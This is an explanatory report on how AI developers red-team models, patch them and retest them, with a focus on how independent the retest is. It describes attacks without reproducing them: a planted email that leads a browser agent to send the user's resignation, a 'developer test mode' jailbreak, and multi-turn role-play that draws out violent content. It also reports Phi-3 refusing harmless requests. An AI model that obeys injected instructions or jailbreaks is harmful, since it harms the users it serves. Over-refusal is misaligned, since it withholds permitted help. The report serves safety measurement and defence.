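# Patch-and-retest cycles in AI red-teaming and the independence of the retest

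## How a patch-and-retest cycle works

AI developers use a patch-and-retest cycle to make a system harder to misuse. Human testers or other AI models attack the system. The developer changes the system in response to the attacks that succeeded, then tests it again to see whether the change worked. Large developers run the cycle before and after they release a model, and they cite its results when they argue that the model is safe enough to release.

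The attacking half of the cycle is called red-teaming. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, trace the term to the US military, which by the 1960s used "red teams" to model the Soviet Union's behaviour against a blue team representing the home side. Computer security borrowed the idea later. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recounts that few AI researchers knew of red-teaming when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but that within a year the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what was then the largest AI red-teaming exercise. In this report, a red team is any group of people or models that attacks an AI system to find failures, and a finding is an attack that worked, recorded with the system's output. A patch is any change the developer makes in response to findings, and a retest is a test of the patched system to see whether the patch worked.

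Most attacks are jailbreaks or prompt injections. A jailbreak is an input from a user that gets a system to give help its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests without being redesigned for each one. In a prompt injection, a third party hides hostile instructions in material the model will read, such as an email or a web page, and the user is usually the victim. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an example from the company's own testing of a browser agent, a model that reads web pages and acts on them for the user. The attacker planted an email in the user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, followed its instructions, and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive.

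### The attack success rate

Red teams often sum up their results as an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that produce the forbidden behaviour. The same system can have a very low or very high rate, depending on the testers' methods.

The choice of attacks matters most in a retest. In January 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a set of simulated workplaces, and described the results in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model, using a random subset of the tasks, and tried them on the rest. The success rate rose to 81%, although the model had not changed.

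The harmful requests need the same scrutiny. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) re-examined 160 published requests that an earlier study had used to compare jailbreaks. That study had reported success rates above 80% on two OpenAI models for its political category. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of the ten requests in that category would clearly break OpenAI's policy if answered. They judged seven to be borderline and two plainly harmless. Part of the high success rate therefore came from models answering requests that the policy allowed.

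The result of a retest also depends on the number of attempts. Language models give varying answers to the same input, so an attack that fails once may succeed on the tenth attempt. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *K* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. With *p* at 1% and 392 attempts, that comes to 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues found a paper that scored its own method on the best of 392 responses per request, scored a rival method on a single response, and concluded that its own method was more effective. They also ran the 160 requests on a Llama 2 chat model without a jailbreak. When they sampled 50 answers to each request at a high randomness setting, they got at least one success on 83% of the requests.

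The number of attempts per request can change how effective a patch appears in a retest. Suppose a patch halves the chance of success per attempt, from 2% to 1%. A test with one attempt per request would show the halving, but a test with 392 attempts would show a fall from 99.96% to 98%, which looks like almost no improvement. Both results would be correct, and which one matters depends on how many attempts a real attacker can make.

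An average success rate can also hide large differences between tasks. When CAISI repeated each of five hijacking tasks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every task had a 57% chance of success per attempt, 25 attempts would have raised the average to almost 100%, so some of the tasks must have failed almost every time.

Finally, the grader, whether a person or a program, makes mistakes in deciding which outputs count as failures. If α is the attack's true success rate, the expected measured rate is the grader's true-positive rate times α, plus its false-positive rate times (1 − α). Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both fail exactly half the time and the grader is 80% accurate on each. Because the grader errs in different directions on the two systems, the measured rates are 46% and 60%. In a retest, the two systems are the same model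 before and after the patch. A patch that changes the style of the model's refusals could therefore change the measured rate without making the model safer, or could hide a real gain. A similar problem has occurred in comparisons between models, where researchers found that graders often mistook one characteristic safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful answer.

### One turn of the cycle

The red team first chooses what to attack and with what access. Some of the work is manual and some is automated. For its browser agent, OpenAI trained an attacker model that drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator. The attacker receives a full trace of how the agent would reason and act, and revises the draft several times before finalizing it.

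When an attack works, the red team records it: the whole exchange, the version of the system and its settings. The record has to be good enough for someone else to repeat the attack. During outside testing of its September 2026 model, described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company asked testers to hand over complete attack records for this reason. (A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes alongside a model.)

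Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, write from Microsoft's experience that a conventional security flaw is usually reproducible, explainable and easy to rate for severity. With a harmful answer from a language model, the team often does not know how likely the same prompt is to work again, why it worked, or which other prompts would also work. To reproduce such a finding, the team has to run the attack many times and estimate how often it succeeds.

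Next the developer groups the findings by cause, so as to fix weaknesses rather than single prompts. This is harder with models than with ordinary software. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a video-processing application that contained an outdated component with a known type of flaw. The diagnosis made the fix clear, and the product team updated the component and isolated it from the network. In another of their cases, a model that usually refused harmful requests in text often complied when the same requests arrived inside an image. The recorded cause is "insufficient" safety training, which nearly restates the finding. A developer can group such attacks by how they look, but attacks that look alike may not share a cause, and a patch for the group may not reach the underlying weakness. Some findings also expose a gap in the developer's policies. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people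 and AI* (2024) describes a stage after each campaign when staff decide whether an example breaks an existing policy or calls for a new one.

After patching the system, the developer retests it, at a minimum by rerunning the recorded attacks. A more demanding retest adds new ones. The retest also needs harmless requests, because a system that refuses everything would pass a test made up only of attacks. The developer releases the system if the results are satisfactory; otherwise the cycle starts over. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and found no material regressions. It also searched for new techniques and found further jailbreaks, then patched them and continued testing.

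### What a patch can change

A developer can change the model's weights, the numerical parameters learned in training. Each finding then becomes a training example that pairs an attack with the response the developer wanted. When OpenAI retrained its Atlas browser agent, it prioritized attacks that the current agent failed to resist, and it released the retrained version to all users in December 2025.

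Classifiers are separate models that scan inputs and outputs and can block them. Developers can add findings to a classifier's training set as labelled examples, and can also use findings to revise the written policy that a monitoring model applies. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes fast classifiers that flag conversations on dangerous topics and pass them to a slower reasoning model, which decides whether to block. Some of the fast classifiers read the main model's internal activations. OpenAI has to train those classifiers separately for each model, so a patch to the main model's weights may unintentionally disrupt them.

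The quickest thing to change is the system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer places before the conversation. The developer turns a finding into a new rule or warning. OpenAI says it supplies its agents' confirmation policy as instructions partly so that it can update the policy quickly when a problem appears.

Account rules apply to users. Red-team findings show which patterns to look for, such as repeated attempts to chain software exploits, and an account that crosses a threshold may be monitored more closely, restricted or banned. This kind of patch can leave the attack itself working, so a retest that sends each attack once from a fresh account would not detect the patch.

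The retest therefore has to run on the part of the system that the patch changed. The standard jailbreak evaluation in the GPT-5.6 card runs on the model without the production safeguards, so even an excellent new filter would not change its score.

### From Phi-3 to GPT-5.6

Microsoft published one of the fullest early accounts of the cycle. Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training*, describe how the company prepared Phi-3, a family of language models of which the smallest could run on a phone, through what they call a "break-fix" cycle. It had five stages:

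1. The training team assembled safety data from public datasets and wrote further data in response to the red team's reports.
2. It trained the model on this material, mixed with ordinary examples of good answers.
3. It ran automated safety tests to pick the versions worth attacking.
4. A central red team, working separately from the training team, attacked those versions.
5. The findings, together with the test results, showed where the next round of training data should go.

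The red team posed as two types of attacker. A "low-skilled adversary" asked directly for harmful content, while an "intermediate adversary" used publicly known jailbreaks, simple encodings and conversations that escalated step by step. Software generated and scored many of the attacks, and team members checked the scores by hand.

Haider and colleagues ran a set of the red team's prompts on the models before and after several rounds of the cycle. Harmful output fell by 75% on average. They present this as evidence that the cycle as a whole works, and a reduction that large is hard to attribute to noise. But the prompts came from the same red team whose reports had shaped the training data, and having different people attack and fix the model doesn't remove this source of bias, though it guards against some others. When the red team later tested a successor, Phi-3.5-MoE, the model typically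 refused direct requests and resisted common jailbreaks, but a role-playing strategy spread over several turns still drew out violent content, hate speech and fake news in all four languages tested.

The cycle also made the models less useful. On a public test that mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound alarming, Phi-3-small refused 96.5% of the harmful requests and 26.4% of the harmless ones. The larger Phi-3-medium refused 79.0% and 12.4%, respectively.

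By July 2026 the same loop had become a standing commitment at the largest developers. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI writes that as jailbreaks come in, "we reproduce, mitigate and retest for them so that gaps are addressed." OpenAI reports that the best universal jailbreak its automated search had found got through the full set of safeguards on 10% of cybersecurity tasks at first, and on none after further patches. It states this result only "for this attack", so the result doesn't cover other jailbreaks.

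### Finding failures and measuring safety

Developers use red-teaming for two purposes. One is to find failures, which takes only a single successful attack, and how the red team found it hardly matters. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use an "existence proof". The other is to measure how safe a system is, which requires a stated population of attacks, a fair sample from it, a fixed number of tries and a grader whose errors the testers know.

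Tactics that are good for finding failures can make it harder to measure how often attacks succeed. A team looking for failures should drop attacks that aren't working and concentrate on the system's weak points, so its final success rate reflects its tactics as much as the system. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* covers a public competition that CAISI helped to analyse. Participants made more than 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models, and at least one succeeded against every model. This shows that all 13 models can be hijacked, but the number of successes alone is not enough to estimate how often an ordinary attacker would succeed.

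Red-teaming exercises have seldom made their purpose clear. Feffer and colleagues examined six of them, including those for GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude, and surveyed 104 research papers. They found no agreed definition of red-teaming and no standard for reporting it. Some organisations ran a single round, others several. Crowdworkers short of time repeatedly returned to whatever type of harm was easiest to produce. All six exercises uncovered problematic behaviour, but none led the developer to withhold the model, and only half resulted in published examples of that behaviour. Developers often gave few specifics about their patches and followed no common standard for reporting improvement, so outsiders had difficulty telling whether the fixes were sufficient. Feffer and colleagues therefore included a question about retesting in their list for future exercises: how will the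 developer evaluate whether the mitigation works?

System cards in 2026 answer that question more often than the reports of 2023 did, usually with a lower attack success rate. GPT-Red, an attacker model that OpenAI built to find prompt injections, is the clearest example of what such a rate leaves open. OpenAI used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the flagship version of GPT-5.6 then failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, in test environments held out from training. The environments were new, but the attacker was the same model whose attacks had been used for the patch. When the same team or model supplies the material for both the patch and the retest, the result doesn't show how much of the improvement would survive a change in the attacks or the attacker, or how much the patch guaranteed before the retest, though readers naturally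 take it as a measure of how well the system resists attack.

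## What it means for a retest to be independent

OpenAI's retest of GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red was independent of the training environments but not of the attacker. Readers learn little from the word "independent" unless the developer also says what the retest was independent of.

Independence depends partly on the kind of retest. A replay repeats the attacks the developer used to build the patch. A same-source retest uses new attacks from the same team, the same attacker model or the same attack family (attacks that rely on the same weakness or style). In an adaptive retest, the attacker studies the patched system and changes the attack in response. A retest can be both same-source and adaptive, because the team that produced the original findings may also adapt its attacks to the patch. The GPT-Red result came from a same-source retest.

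### Four kinds of independence

A retest has case independence if the developer did not use its individual attacks to make the patch. Machine-learning researchers follow the same rule when they keep training data and test data apart. Case independence is easy to achieve, since changing a few words in an old prompt produces a new one. It can be lost once the developer has seen the retest's attacks, because the developer can train on them before the next round. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that outside auditors work in environments where the developer cannot observe the tests, partly to prevent "teaching to the test".

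Method independence is more demanding. It requires the retest to use only attack families that were absent from the findings behind the patch. Sorting attacks into families takes judgement, and a claim of method independence is hard to assess without a list of the families the findings covered.

Tester independence concerns who does the attacking. It requires people or attacker models that neither produced the findings nor saw them.

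Institutional independence means that the tester does not rely on the developer for pay, access or permission to publish. Brundage and colleagues argue that a fee that does not depend on the result is not enough, because an auditor may still suspect that future work or continued access depends on a favourable report. They would bar auditors from holding a direct financial stake in the company, and audit firms from depending on one client for a material share of their revenue. Other industries typically cap that share at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. Brundage and colleagues concede that the cap may have to be higher in AI, which has few frontier developers to serve as clients. A company's internal audit department does not meet their standard on its own, even if it has some freedom from the product teams.

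A retest can have any of these without having the others, as the following cases show.

| Retest | Case | Method | Tester | Institutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outside institute replays the developer's prompts | No | No | No | Possibly |
| The developer's own team tries a wholly new attack | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A new team reads the old report, then writes its own attacks | Yes | Depends on how it uses the report | No | Possibly |
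| A new attacker model trains on the old findings | Usually | Doubtful | No | Depends on who runs it |
| A new team that has seen no findings uses well-known jailbreaks | Uncertain | Doubtful | Yes | Possibly |

Most people would call the outside institute independent, yet its retest has at most one of the four kinds of independence. It lacks even tester independence, because the developer gave the institute the findings. In its 2025 report on third-party assessments, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, calls this work "replication testing". The Forum classes it as confirmation of the developer's own results and distinguishes it from "robustness" assessments, in which outsiders apply their own methods. An outsider who follows the documented procedure may find that the developer made a mistake in running the test, that the scoring was biased, or that the result changes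 with small differences in wording or settings. Replication can therefore check the accuracy of the developer's report, but it reveals little about how well the patch works against attacks other than the ones that prompted it.

When the developer's own team brings a wholly new attack, the result is direct evidence of how widely the patch works, but people outside the company have to trust the company's account of it. The Forum accepts that internal staff can do open-ended assessments if they are sufficiently independent of the teams that ran the earlier tests. Brundage and colleagues would not call those staff independent. The two sources disagree less than it seems, because the Forum is concerned with the variety of methods, and Brundage and colleagues with whether an outsider should believe the result.

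A team that has read the old report is harder to classify. It fails the strict definition of tester independence, which may seem harsh because reading the report could improve its work. The Forum suggests giving adversarial testers documentation of known vulnerabilities so that they don't waste effort rediscovering them. A team that uses the report as a list of things to avoid gives up tester independence but gains method independence. However, the team also learns from the report which weaknesses the developer thinks are important, and it may end up searching near them. The attacks are better evidence of method independence than the team's intentions, so a reviewer can compare the new attacks with the old ones to see whether the families differ.

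An attacker model trained on the earlier findings should count as having seen them, even if its weights are new. Otherwise a developer could create an "independent" tester by training another copy. Such a model will probably produce variations on the old attacks, although a long search might lead it to something different. Two attacker models have a weaker form of this problem if they start from the same base model or are trained on the same public collection of jailbreaks. Neither was trained on the other's findings, but both may find the same attacks.

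Using an independent tester makes a new method more likely but does not guarantee one, because human newcomers can also repeat earlier attacks. Microsoft's red team for Phi-3 drew on publicly known jailbreaks, and an outsider who started with the same public material would have tried many of the same attacks without seeing the team's findings.

None of the four definitions covers the grader. If the program that chose the training examples for the patch also scores the retest, the patched model may have learned to give responses that the program wrongly passes. A retest could then use new attacks from new people and still overstate how well the patch works.

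### An independent tester can be weak

Independence describes how the retest relates to the patch and the developer, not how capable the tester is. A university group with its own funding, no contact with the developer and a week for testing may fail to break a system that a skilled attacker would break in an afternoon.

In CAISI's hijacking tests, an outsider using only the strongest existing attack would have found a far lower success rate than the red teamers who designed attacks for the model did. Better funding or a less restrictive contract would not have changed that.

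Brundage and colleagues treat expertise as a separate requirement. Auditors need deep knowledge of AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, and some work needs specialists in a particular danger, such as biological weapons. The Frontier Model Forum warns that the outcome of adversarial testing depends heavily on the testers' skill and creativity, and that few people have both skill at drawing out a model's capabilities and knowledge of the relevant field.

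Testers can partly check whether the new attacks are too weak by also running them on the unpatched system. If the attacks fail there too, their failure against the patched system is no evidence that the patch worked. This can happen even when the attacks are new and come from an independent team. The check is only partial because attacks that beat the old system may still be too weak to expose what is wrong with the new one.

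### Can the same evidence be used twice?

The usual complaint against replays rests on an argument that has a long history in the philosophy of science. Set out in steps, it runs as follows:

1. Evidence that a developer used to build a fix cannot also support the fix.
2. A replay uses the evidence from which the developer built the fix.
3. So a passed replay does not support the claim that the system is safe in general.

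The conclusion is close to correct, but the premises need repair.

Philosophers call evidence "use-novel" for a theory if nobody built the theory to fit it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the debate over whether only use-novel evidence supports a theory. The philosopher Ronald Giere argued in 1984 that only such evidence does. If a scientist builds the known facts into a hypothesis, those facts "had no chance of refuting the hypothesis", so their agreement with it doesn't support it. Many people raise the same objection to replaying the original prompts after a patch. The developer trained the model to refuse those prompts, so they expect it to refuse them.

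Colin Howson, another philosopher, replied with a counterexample. Someone draws tickets from an urn of black and white tickets, putting each one back before drawing again, and uses the share of black tickets in the sample to estimate the share in the urn. The estimate comes from the sample, yet the sample is also excellent evidence for the estimate, and the only evidence. A flat ban on using evidence twice would therefore rule out ordinary statistics.

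John Worrall, who had helped develop the idea of use-novelty, tried to keep what was right in it. In *Theory-Confirmation and History* (2006), he separates support for a specific version of a theory from support for the general theory behind it. In one of his examples, from nineteenth-century optics, the wave theory of light does not state the wavelength of sodium light, so a physicist calculates it from the measured spacing of the bright and dark fringes that the light makes after passing through two slits. For someone who already accepts the wave theory, the fringes are conclusive evidence for the version with that wavelength, but they give a sceptic no reason to accept the wave theory itself.

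Worrall compares this with a creationist who holds that God made the world in 4004 BC and, when confronted with fossils, adds that God put the fossil-like patterns in the rocks. For someone who already believes in the creation, the fossils support that version of it but not the general belief. The wave theory is better placed because it had other evidence in its favour, and because a version with the wavelength filled in predicts the results of further experiments, such as one with a single slit. When such a prediction succeeds, Worrall argues, it supports both the general theory and the specific version.

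A patch has a similar structure. The developer starts with a general assumption, for example that training a model on a few hundred attacks of some type will remove the underlying weakness, and then uses the findings to set the details of the patch. If the patched model passes a replay of the attacks in those findings, the result is evidence that the patch removed the weakness, but only for someone who already accepts the assumption. It gives a doubter little reason to accept the assumption itself. A pass against an attack family that the patch did not draw on is more like the single-slit experiment, because the assumption could have failed that test.

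The comparison is inexact because the physicist uses one set of fringe measurements twice, while a developer who runs a replay reuses the attacks but gets new outputs from a changed system. Those outputs could be bad. The training may not have worked, an engineer may have attached the filter to the wrong version, or a later update may have undone the patch. The second premise is therefore only half true, since the developer has used the attacks before but not the result. Giere's phrase does not fit a replay, which has some chance of failing.

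### Severe tests

*How to Discount Double-Counting When It Counts* (Mayo, 2008) offers a better criterion. Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, holds that a claim gains support only by passing a severe test. A test is severe for a claim if the result fits the claim and the test would very probably have produced a worse fit if the claim were false.

Reused evidence can meet both conditions. Mayo gives the example of Marsha, who measures her desk with a tape measure, reads 150 centimetres, and concludes that the desk is between 149 and 151 centimetres wide. Her conclusion was bound to agree with her measurement because she derived it from that measurement. But if the desk were really 200 centimetres wide, the tape would almost certainly have given a different reading, and she would have reached a different conclusion. Mayo thinks that the ban on double use comes from confusing two probabilities.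 The first is the probability that the procedure yields a conclusion that fits the data, which is 1 in Marsha's case. The second is the probability that it yields a conclusion that fits the data and is false. Only a high value of the second is a reason for distrust.

Katie Steele and Charlotte Werndl draw on climate science to reach a related conclusion in *Model-Selection Theory*, where they call the common intuitions behind the ban "too crude".

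Evidence used to build a fix can therefore sometimes support it. To judge severity, we ask of each claim whether the test would probably expose it if it were false. If the patched system still failed to block the recorded attacks, a replay with enough attempts per attack would very probably show this, so a pass is strong evidence that it now blocks them. The same pass is weak evidence that the system resists attacks in general, because the developer aimed the patch at exactly these attacks and the system would probably pass even if it remained vulnerable to others. The fact that the attacks have been used before does not by itself make the evidence weak.

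When a developer fits a patch to particular attacks, the system becomes more likely to pass a test made of those attacks, even if it is otherwise unsafe. How much more likely depends on the patch. A system prompt rule that names one trick may block only that trick. Updating a faulty software component, as Microsoft did with the video-processing application, removes the flaw itself. A replay after that update would be better evidence than usual, because the engineers already had good reason to think they had found the cause.

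A retest may consist entirely of new attacks and still not be severe, if even a poor patch would stop them. Trying hard is not enough either, because a sincere tester with poor tools may have almost no chance of finding the flaw. Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, rejects the reading of Karl Popper, the source of the term "severity", that treats a sincere attempt to find flaws as sufficient.

### A worked example

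Some arithmetic shows how much the type of retest can matter. The inputs are invented, and nobody has measured them for a real system.

Suppose a patch is either general, meaning that it removed the underlying weakness, or narrow, meaning that it blocks the recorded attacks and some close relatives. Before the retest the odds are even. If a general fix passes the retest with probability *a* and a narrow fix passes with probability *b*, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that the fix is general after a pass:

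P(general | pass) = 0.5*a* / (0.5*a* + 0.5*b*) = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

After a failure, the same calculation uses 1 − *a* and 1 − *b*.

| Retest | General fix passes | Narrow fix passes | Belief that the fix is general, after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | 0.99 | 0.99 | 50% | 50% |
| Same-source | 0.95 | 0.60 | 61% | 11% |
| Adaptive | 0.70 | 0.10 | 88% | 25% |

Passing the replay gives no evidence about which kind of fix was made, because both kinds pass it equally often, however high that rate is. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of *a* to *b*, which is 1 for the replay, about 1.6 for the same-source retest and 7 for the adaptive retest.

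A failed same-source retest lowers belief that the fix is general the most, to 11%. A general fix would seldom fail that retest, but it fails the adaptive one 30% of the time, perhaps because the attacker finds an unrelated weakness. A developer who expects the patch to be narrow could therefore learn a good deal from a same-source retest, for less than it costs to hire an adaptive attacker.

Before anyone knows which kind of fix it is, the chance of a pass is 99% for the replay, about 78% for the same-source retest and 40% for the adaptive retest. A developer that mainly wants to report a pass therefore has an incentive to choose the replay, which is the least informative of the three.

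Mayo would object to reading these percentages as a full account of the evidence. Her 2025 article uses a borrowed example to criticise tests that compare two hypotheses when others are possible. A single white swan refutes the hypothesis that all swans are black and is quite likely if 90% of swans are white. The comparison favours the 90% hypothesis as strongly as any comparison could, but one swan does little to show that 90% is the right figure.

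The objection applies here because the patch might be a general fix, a narrow fix, or no fix at all. Suppose that all three are equally likely beforehand and that a useless patch passes the replay with probability 0.10. A passed replay then cuts the probability that the patch is useless from 33% to about 5%, and raises the probability of a general fix from 33% to 48%. The replay helps rule out a useless patch, but it still can't distinguish a general fix from a narrow one.

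Passing the adaptive retest is weaker evidence in the same way. A fix might cover every attack family this particular attacker can think of, but not the rest. It would pass as often as a general fix, with probability 0.70. If general fixes, narrow fixes and fixes of this third kind are equally likely before the retest, a pass raises the probability of a general fix from 33% to only 47%. The figure in the table is 88% because the calculation leaves out the third kind.

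Mayo's alternative is to report how severely the claim has passed. If the claim of generality can be false only because the fix is narrow, the severity of a pass is 1 − *b*, which is 0.01 for the replay, 0.40 for the same-source retest and 0.90 for the adaptive retest. If the fix could also be partly general, the adaptive retest's severity against that possibility is only 0.30. In *A Bayesian perspective on severity*, van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022) defend a Bayesian treatment instead, and argue that Mayo's version neglects the research context and how specific a hypothesis's predictions are. The two approaches rank these three retests in the same order, but differ on whether the evidence changes when a developer keeps retesting until it gets a pass.

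### Knowledge of the system

A returning team's knowledge of the system weakens the case for bringing in a new tester. The team remembers which attacks nearly worked, how the safeguards behave when they are about to fail, and perhaps how the developer made the patch. An attacker needs this knowledge to adapt. The Frontier Model Forum credits internal teams with deep knowledge of their systems and development processes, and outsiders with fresh perspectives and different methods. A new tester may spend most of a short engagement learning what the returning team already knows.

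In the worked example, this can outweigh independence. Suppose a newcomer has little time and no documentation, so a general fix passes the newcomer's retest with probability 0.95 and a narrow fix passes with probability 0.90. A pass then raises belief in a general fix only from 50% to 51%. If the returning team can carry out the adaptive retest in the table, its pass raises that belief to 88%, even though the team has no tester independence. A developer would therefore learn much less from the retest by replacing the returning team with the newcomer.

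The returning team's knowledge has a drawback, however, because the developer based the patch on that same knowledge. If the team never thought of attacking through images, its findings included no image attacks, so the developer probably didn't patch against them, and the team may well overlook them again. Familiarity helps a team attack harder in the places it knows, where the patch is likely to be strongest. A team that recommended the patch may also have a conflict of interest, since it has some reason to hope that the patch works, even if its members try to set that aside.

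Which effect is larger depends on the system and the people. A returning team that only varies its old attacks is running a same-source retest, however well it knows the system. A returning team that studies how the patch works and looks for a way around it may be the most dangerous attacker available. The developer should therefore choose testers based on what they will do in the retest and how likely a narrow fix is to survive it.

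A developer can also ease this trade-off, because knowledge of the system differs from knowledge of the findings. It can explain to a new team how the system's filters fit together, and give the team generous access and time, without showing it which attacks led to the patch. The team then keeps its tester independence and loses much of its disadvantage, though not all, since some of what a returning team knows comes from having attacked the system and can't easily be written down.

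Institutional independence is harder to reconcile with expertise, because many of the people who know frontier systems best have worked for the companies that build them. Brundage and colleagues point out that many of these experts hold shares in the companies, and that excluding them all might leave too few qualified auditors. They suggest that lead auditors hold no direct shares in the company they audit, and that other team members disclose theirs. If a long waiting period would exclude too many recent employees, they would let those people work as subcontractors on narrow technical tasks, under a lead auditor without such ties.

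## Repeating old attacks and trying new ones of the same kind

Replaying the recorded attacks is an easy way to confirm that a patch is in place and stops them. Software engineers repeat such checks, called regression tests, after every later update because an unrelated change can reintroduce an old vulnerability. Language models need these tests at least as much as ordinary software does, because retraining a model to improve one behaviour can unintentionally change others.

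A pass is weak evidence about other attacks, but a failure can be very informative.

### A known jailbreak on a new model

*Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) describes tests that the safety research organisation FAR.AI ran in May 2026 on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek whose weights anyone can download. The model refused every direct request for help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or terrorism. The testers then tried a jailbreak that someone had shared on social media for the model's predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2. The jailbreak is written as if the model were in a developer's test mode without restrictions. It worked unchanged on the new model, with a 100% success rate, and took about 15 minutes of effort. Two other attacks took 45 and 150 minutes, and each had a 99.6% success rate.

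Even a narrow patch aimed at this jailbreak would probably have blocked its exact wording, so the result is strong evidence that there was no working patch. With the invented figures from the earlier example of general, narrow and useless patches, a model's failing the replay raises the probability that its patch is useless from 33% to 98%. We can't tell from the failure whether DeepSeek tried and failed to fix the problem or never tried. Struppek and colleagues leave this open, writing that updates to the safeguards, "if any", failed to deal with a publicly known weakness.

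A developer that had tested only direct requests would have recorded a perfect score for a model that a stranger could break in 15 minutes. Replaying public jailbreaks before release would have exposed the problem while DeepSeek could still correct the weights. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can add filters to its own service but cannot patch their copies.

### Llama 2's two measures

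Meta tracked both old and new attacks when it prepared its Llama 2 chat models. More than 350 people, including employees, contract workers and staff of outside vendors, took part in the red-teaming. According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on the models, the company ran repeated exercises over several months and used data from them to train each new version.

As one of its measures, Meta replayed prompts that had drawn out forbidden answers in earlier exercises. On average, a new version refused 90% of them. The replay lacked case independence because Meta had used data from those exercises for training, so it is more surprising that 10% of the old prompts still worked. Some of the refusals may also be due to chance rather than training, since an attack that succeeded once can fail the next time.

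For the other measure, Meta counted how many successful prompts each person wrote per hour. On the model with 7 billion parameters, this fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds, so the average time per success rose from about 33 minutes to about two and a quarter hours. Unlike a success rate, this measure approximates how much time an attacker needs. But it also depends on who the attackers are, and *Llama 2* does not make clear whether the same people took part in every round.

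If the same people returned for later rounds, their knowledge of the model should have helped them find more failures per hour, but their habits should have had the opposite effect. Meta assigned each participant to a group that worked on one category of risk or one style of attack. Someone who returned to the same group and reused their favourite tricks would have faced a model trained on those tricks. The hourly count would then have dropped even if other styles of attack worked as well as before. Boredom would also lower the count. New recruits wouldn't bring the same habits, but if they were less skilled, they would find fewer failures, and the model would appear to have improved.

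The two measures suggest that the patches closed known holes faster than they slowed the discovery of new ones. The 90% refers to a single step from one version to the next, whereas the fall from 1.8 to 0.45 took several steps. If there were three steps, each would have cut the rate of new successes by about 37%. The comparison is rough, partly because the 90% is an average that may cover models of other sizes. It is also rough because red-teamers move on to whatever still works, so even a good patch would reduce their hourly count by less than the share of holes it closed.

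### New attacks from the same source

Automated attackers make it easier to test how broadly a patch works, because researchers can control exactly which attacks they use to build it. They can then compare how well it works against new attacks of the same kind (in-family) and attacks of other kinds (out-of-family).

Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023) automated the whole cycle in *MART*. They started from a language model with 65 billion parameters and trained one copy as the attacker and another as the target. They also compiled about 2,400 hostile prompts and held back 752 for testing. In each round, the attacker wrote new prompts modelled on those that had worked before, and the target answered them. A reward model, a program trained to score answers, rated the results. The researchers then trained the attacker further on the successful attacks and the target on the safest and most helpful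 answers. After each round, they measured how often the target gave unsafe answers to three sets of prompts.

| Share of unsafe answers | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out prompts from the original collection | 31.38% | 15.43% | 10.11% | 5.85% | 4.79% |
| Prompts from an outside collection by Anthropic | 26.73% | 15.05% | 9.99% | 7.31% | 6.92% |
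| New prompts from the trained attacker | – | 29.74% | 31.89% | 20.33% | 10.21% |

The second round shows how much a fixed set of prompts can miss. Failures on the held-out prompts fell by a third, but the attacker, trained on its latest successes, did slightly better than in the round before. By the end, the target failed about twice as often against the attacker's new prompts as on the held-out set. Ge and colleagues stopped because successful attacks had become too rare to supply enough training data. They suspected further progress would need attacks from outside the loop.

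Ge and colleagues used the same reward model to select the training answers and to score these tests. The target might simply have learned to give answers that the reward model scored highly, so they had people rate the answers too. On the held-out prompts, unsafe answers fell by 85% according to the reward model, but by 54%, from 17.2% to 8.0%, according to the human raters. On Anthropic's prompts the estimates were closer, at 74% and 60% respectively. The reward model's scores thus suggest that the patch worked best on prompts from its own source, while the human ratings suggest that it worked at least as well on the outside collection. The apparent advantage on prompts from the patch's own source may therefore have come from the grader in this experiment.

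Whether a collection of prompts counts as outside also depends on the model being tested. Anthropic's prompts were unfamiliar to Ge and colleagues' own model, but Meta had included Anthropic's matching training data when it trained Llama 2. Ge and colleagues give this as a possible reason for the results of the largest Llama 2 chat model, which they tested for comparison. The reward model marked only 0.7% of its answers to Anthropic's prompts as unsafe, against 2.1% on the held-out prompts.

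### Reaching other attack families

A researcher can separate the two kinds of result by building several patches from different attacks and testing each patch against all of them. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) did this in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming* with Gemma-2b-it, a small model from Google. They generated 1,024 attack prompts with each of six methods and paired the prompts with refusals. They then trained six copies of the model, one on each method's prompts, and attacked every copy with all six methods.

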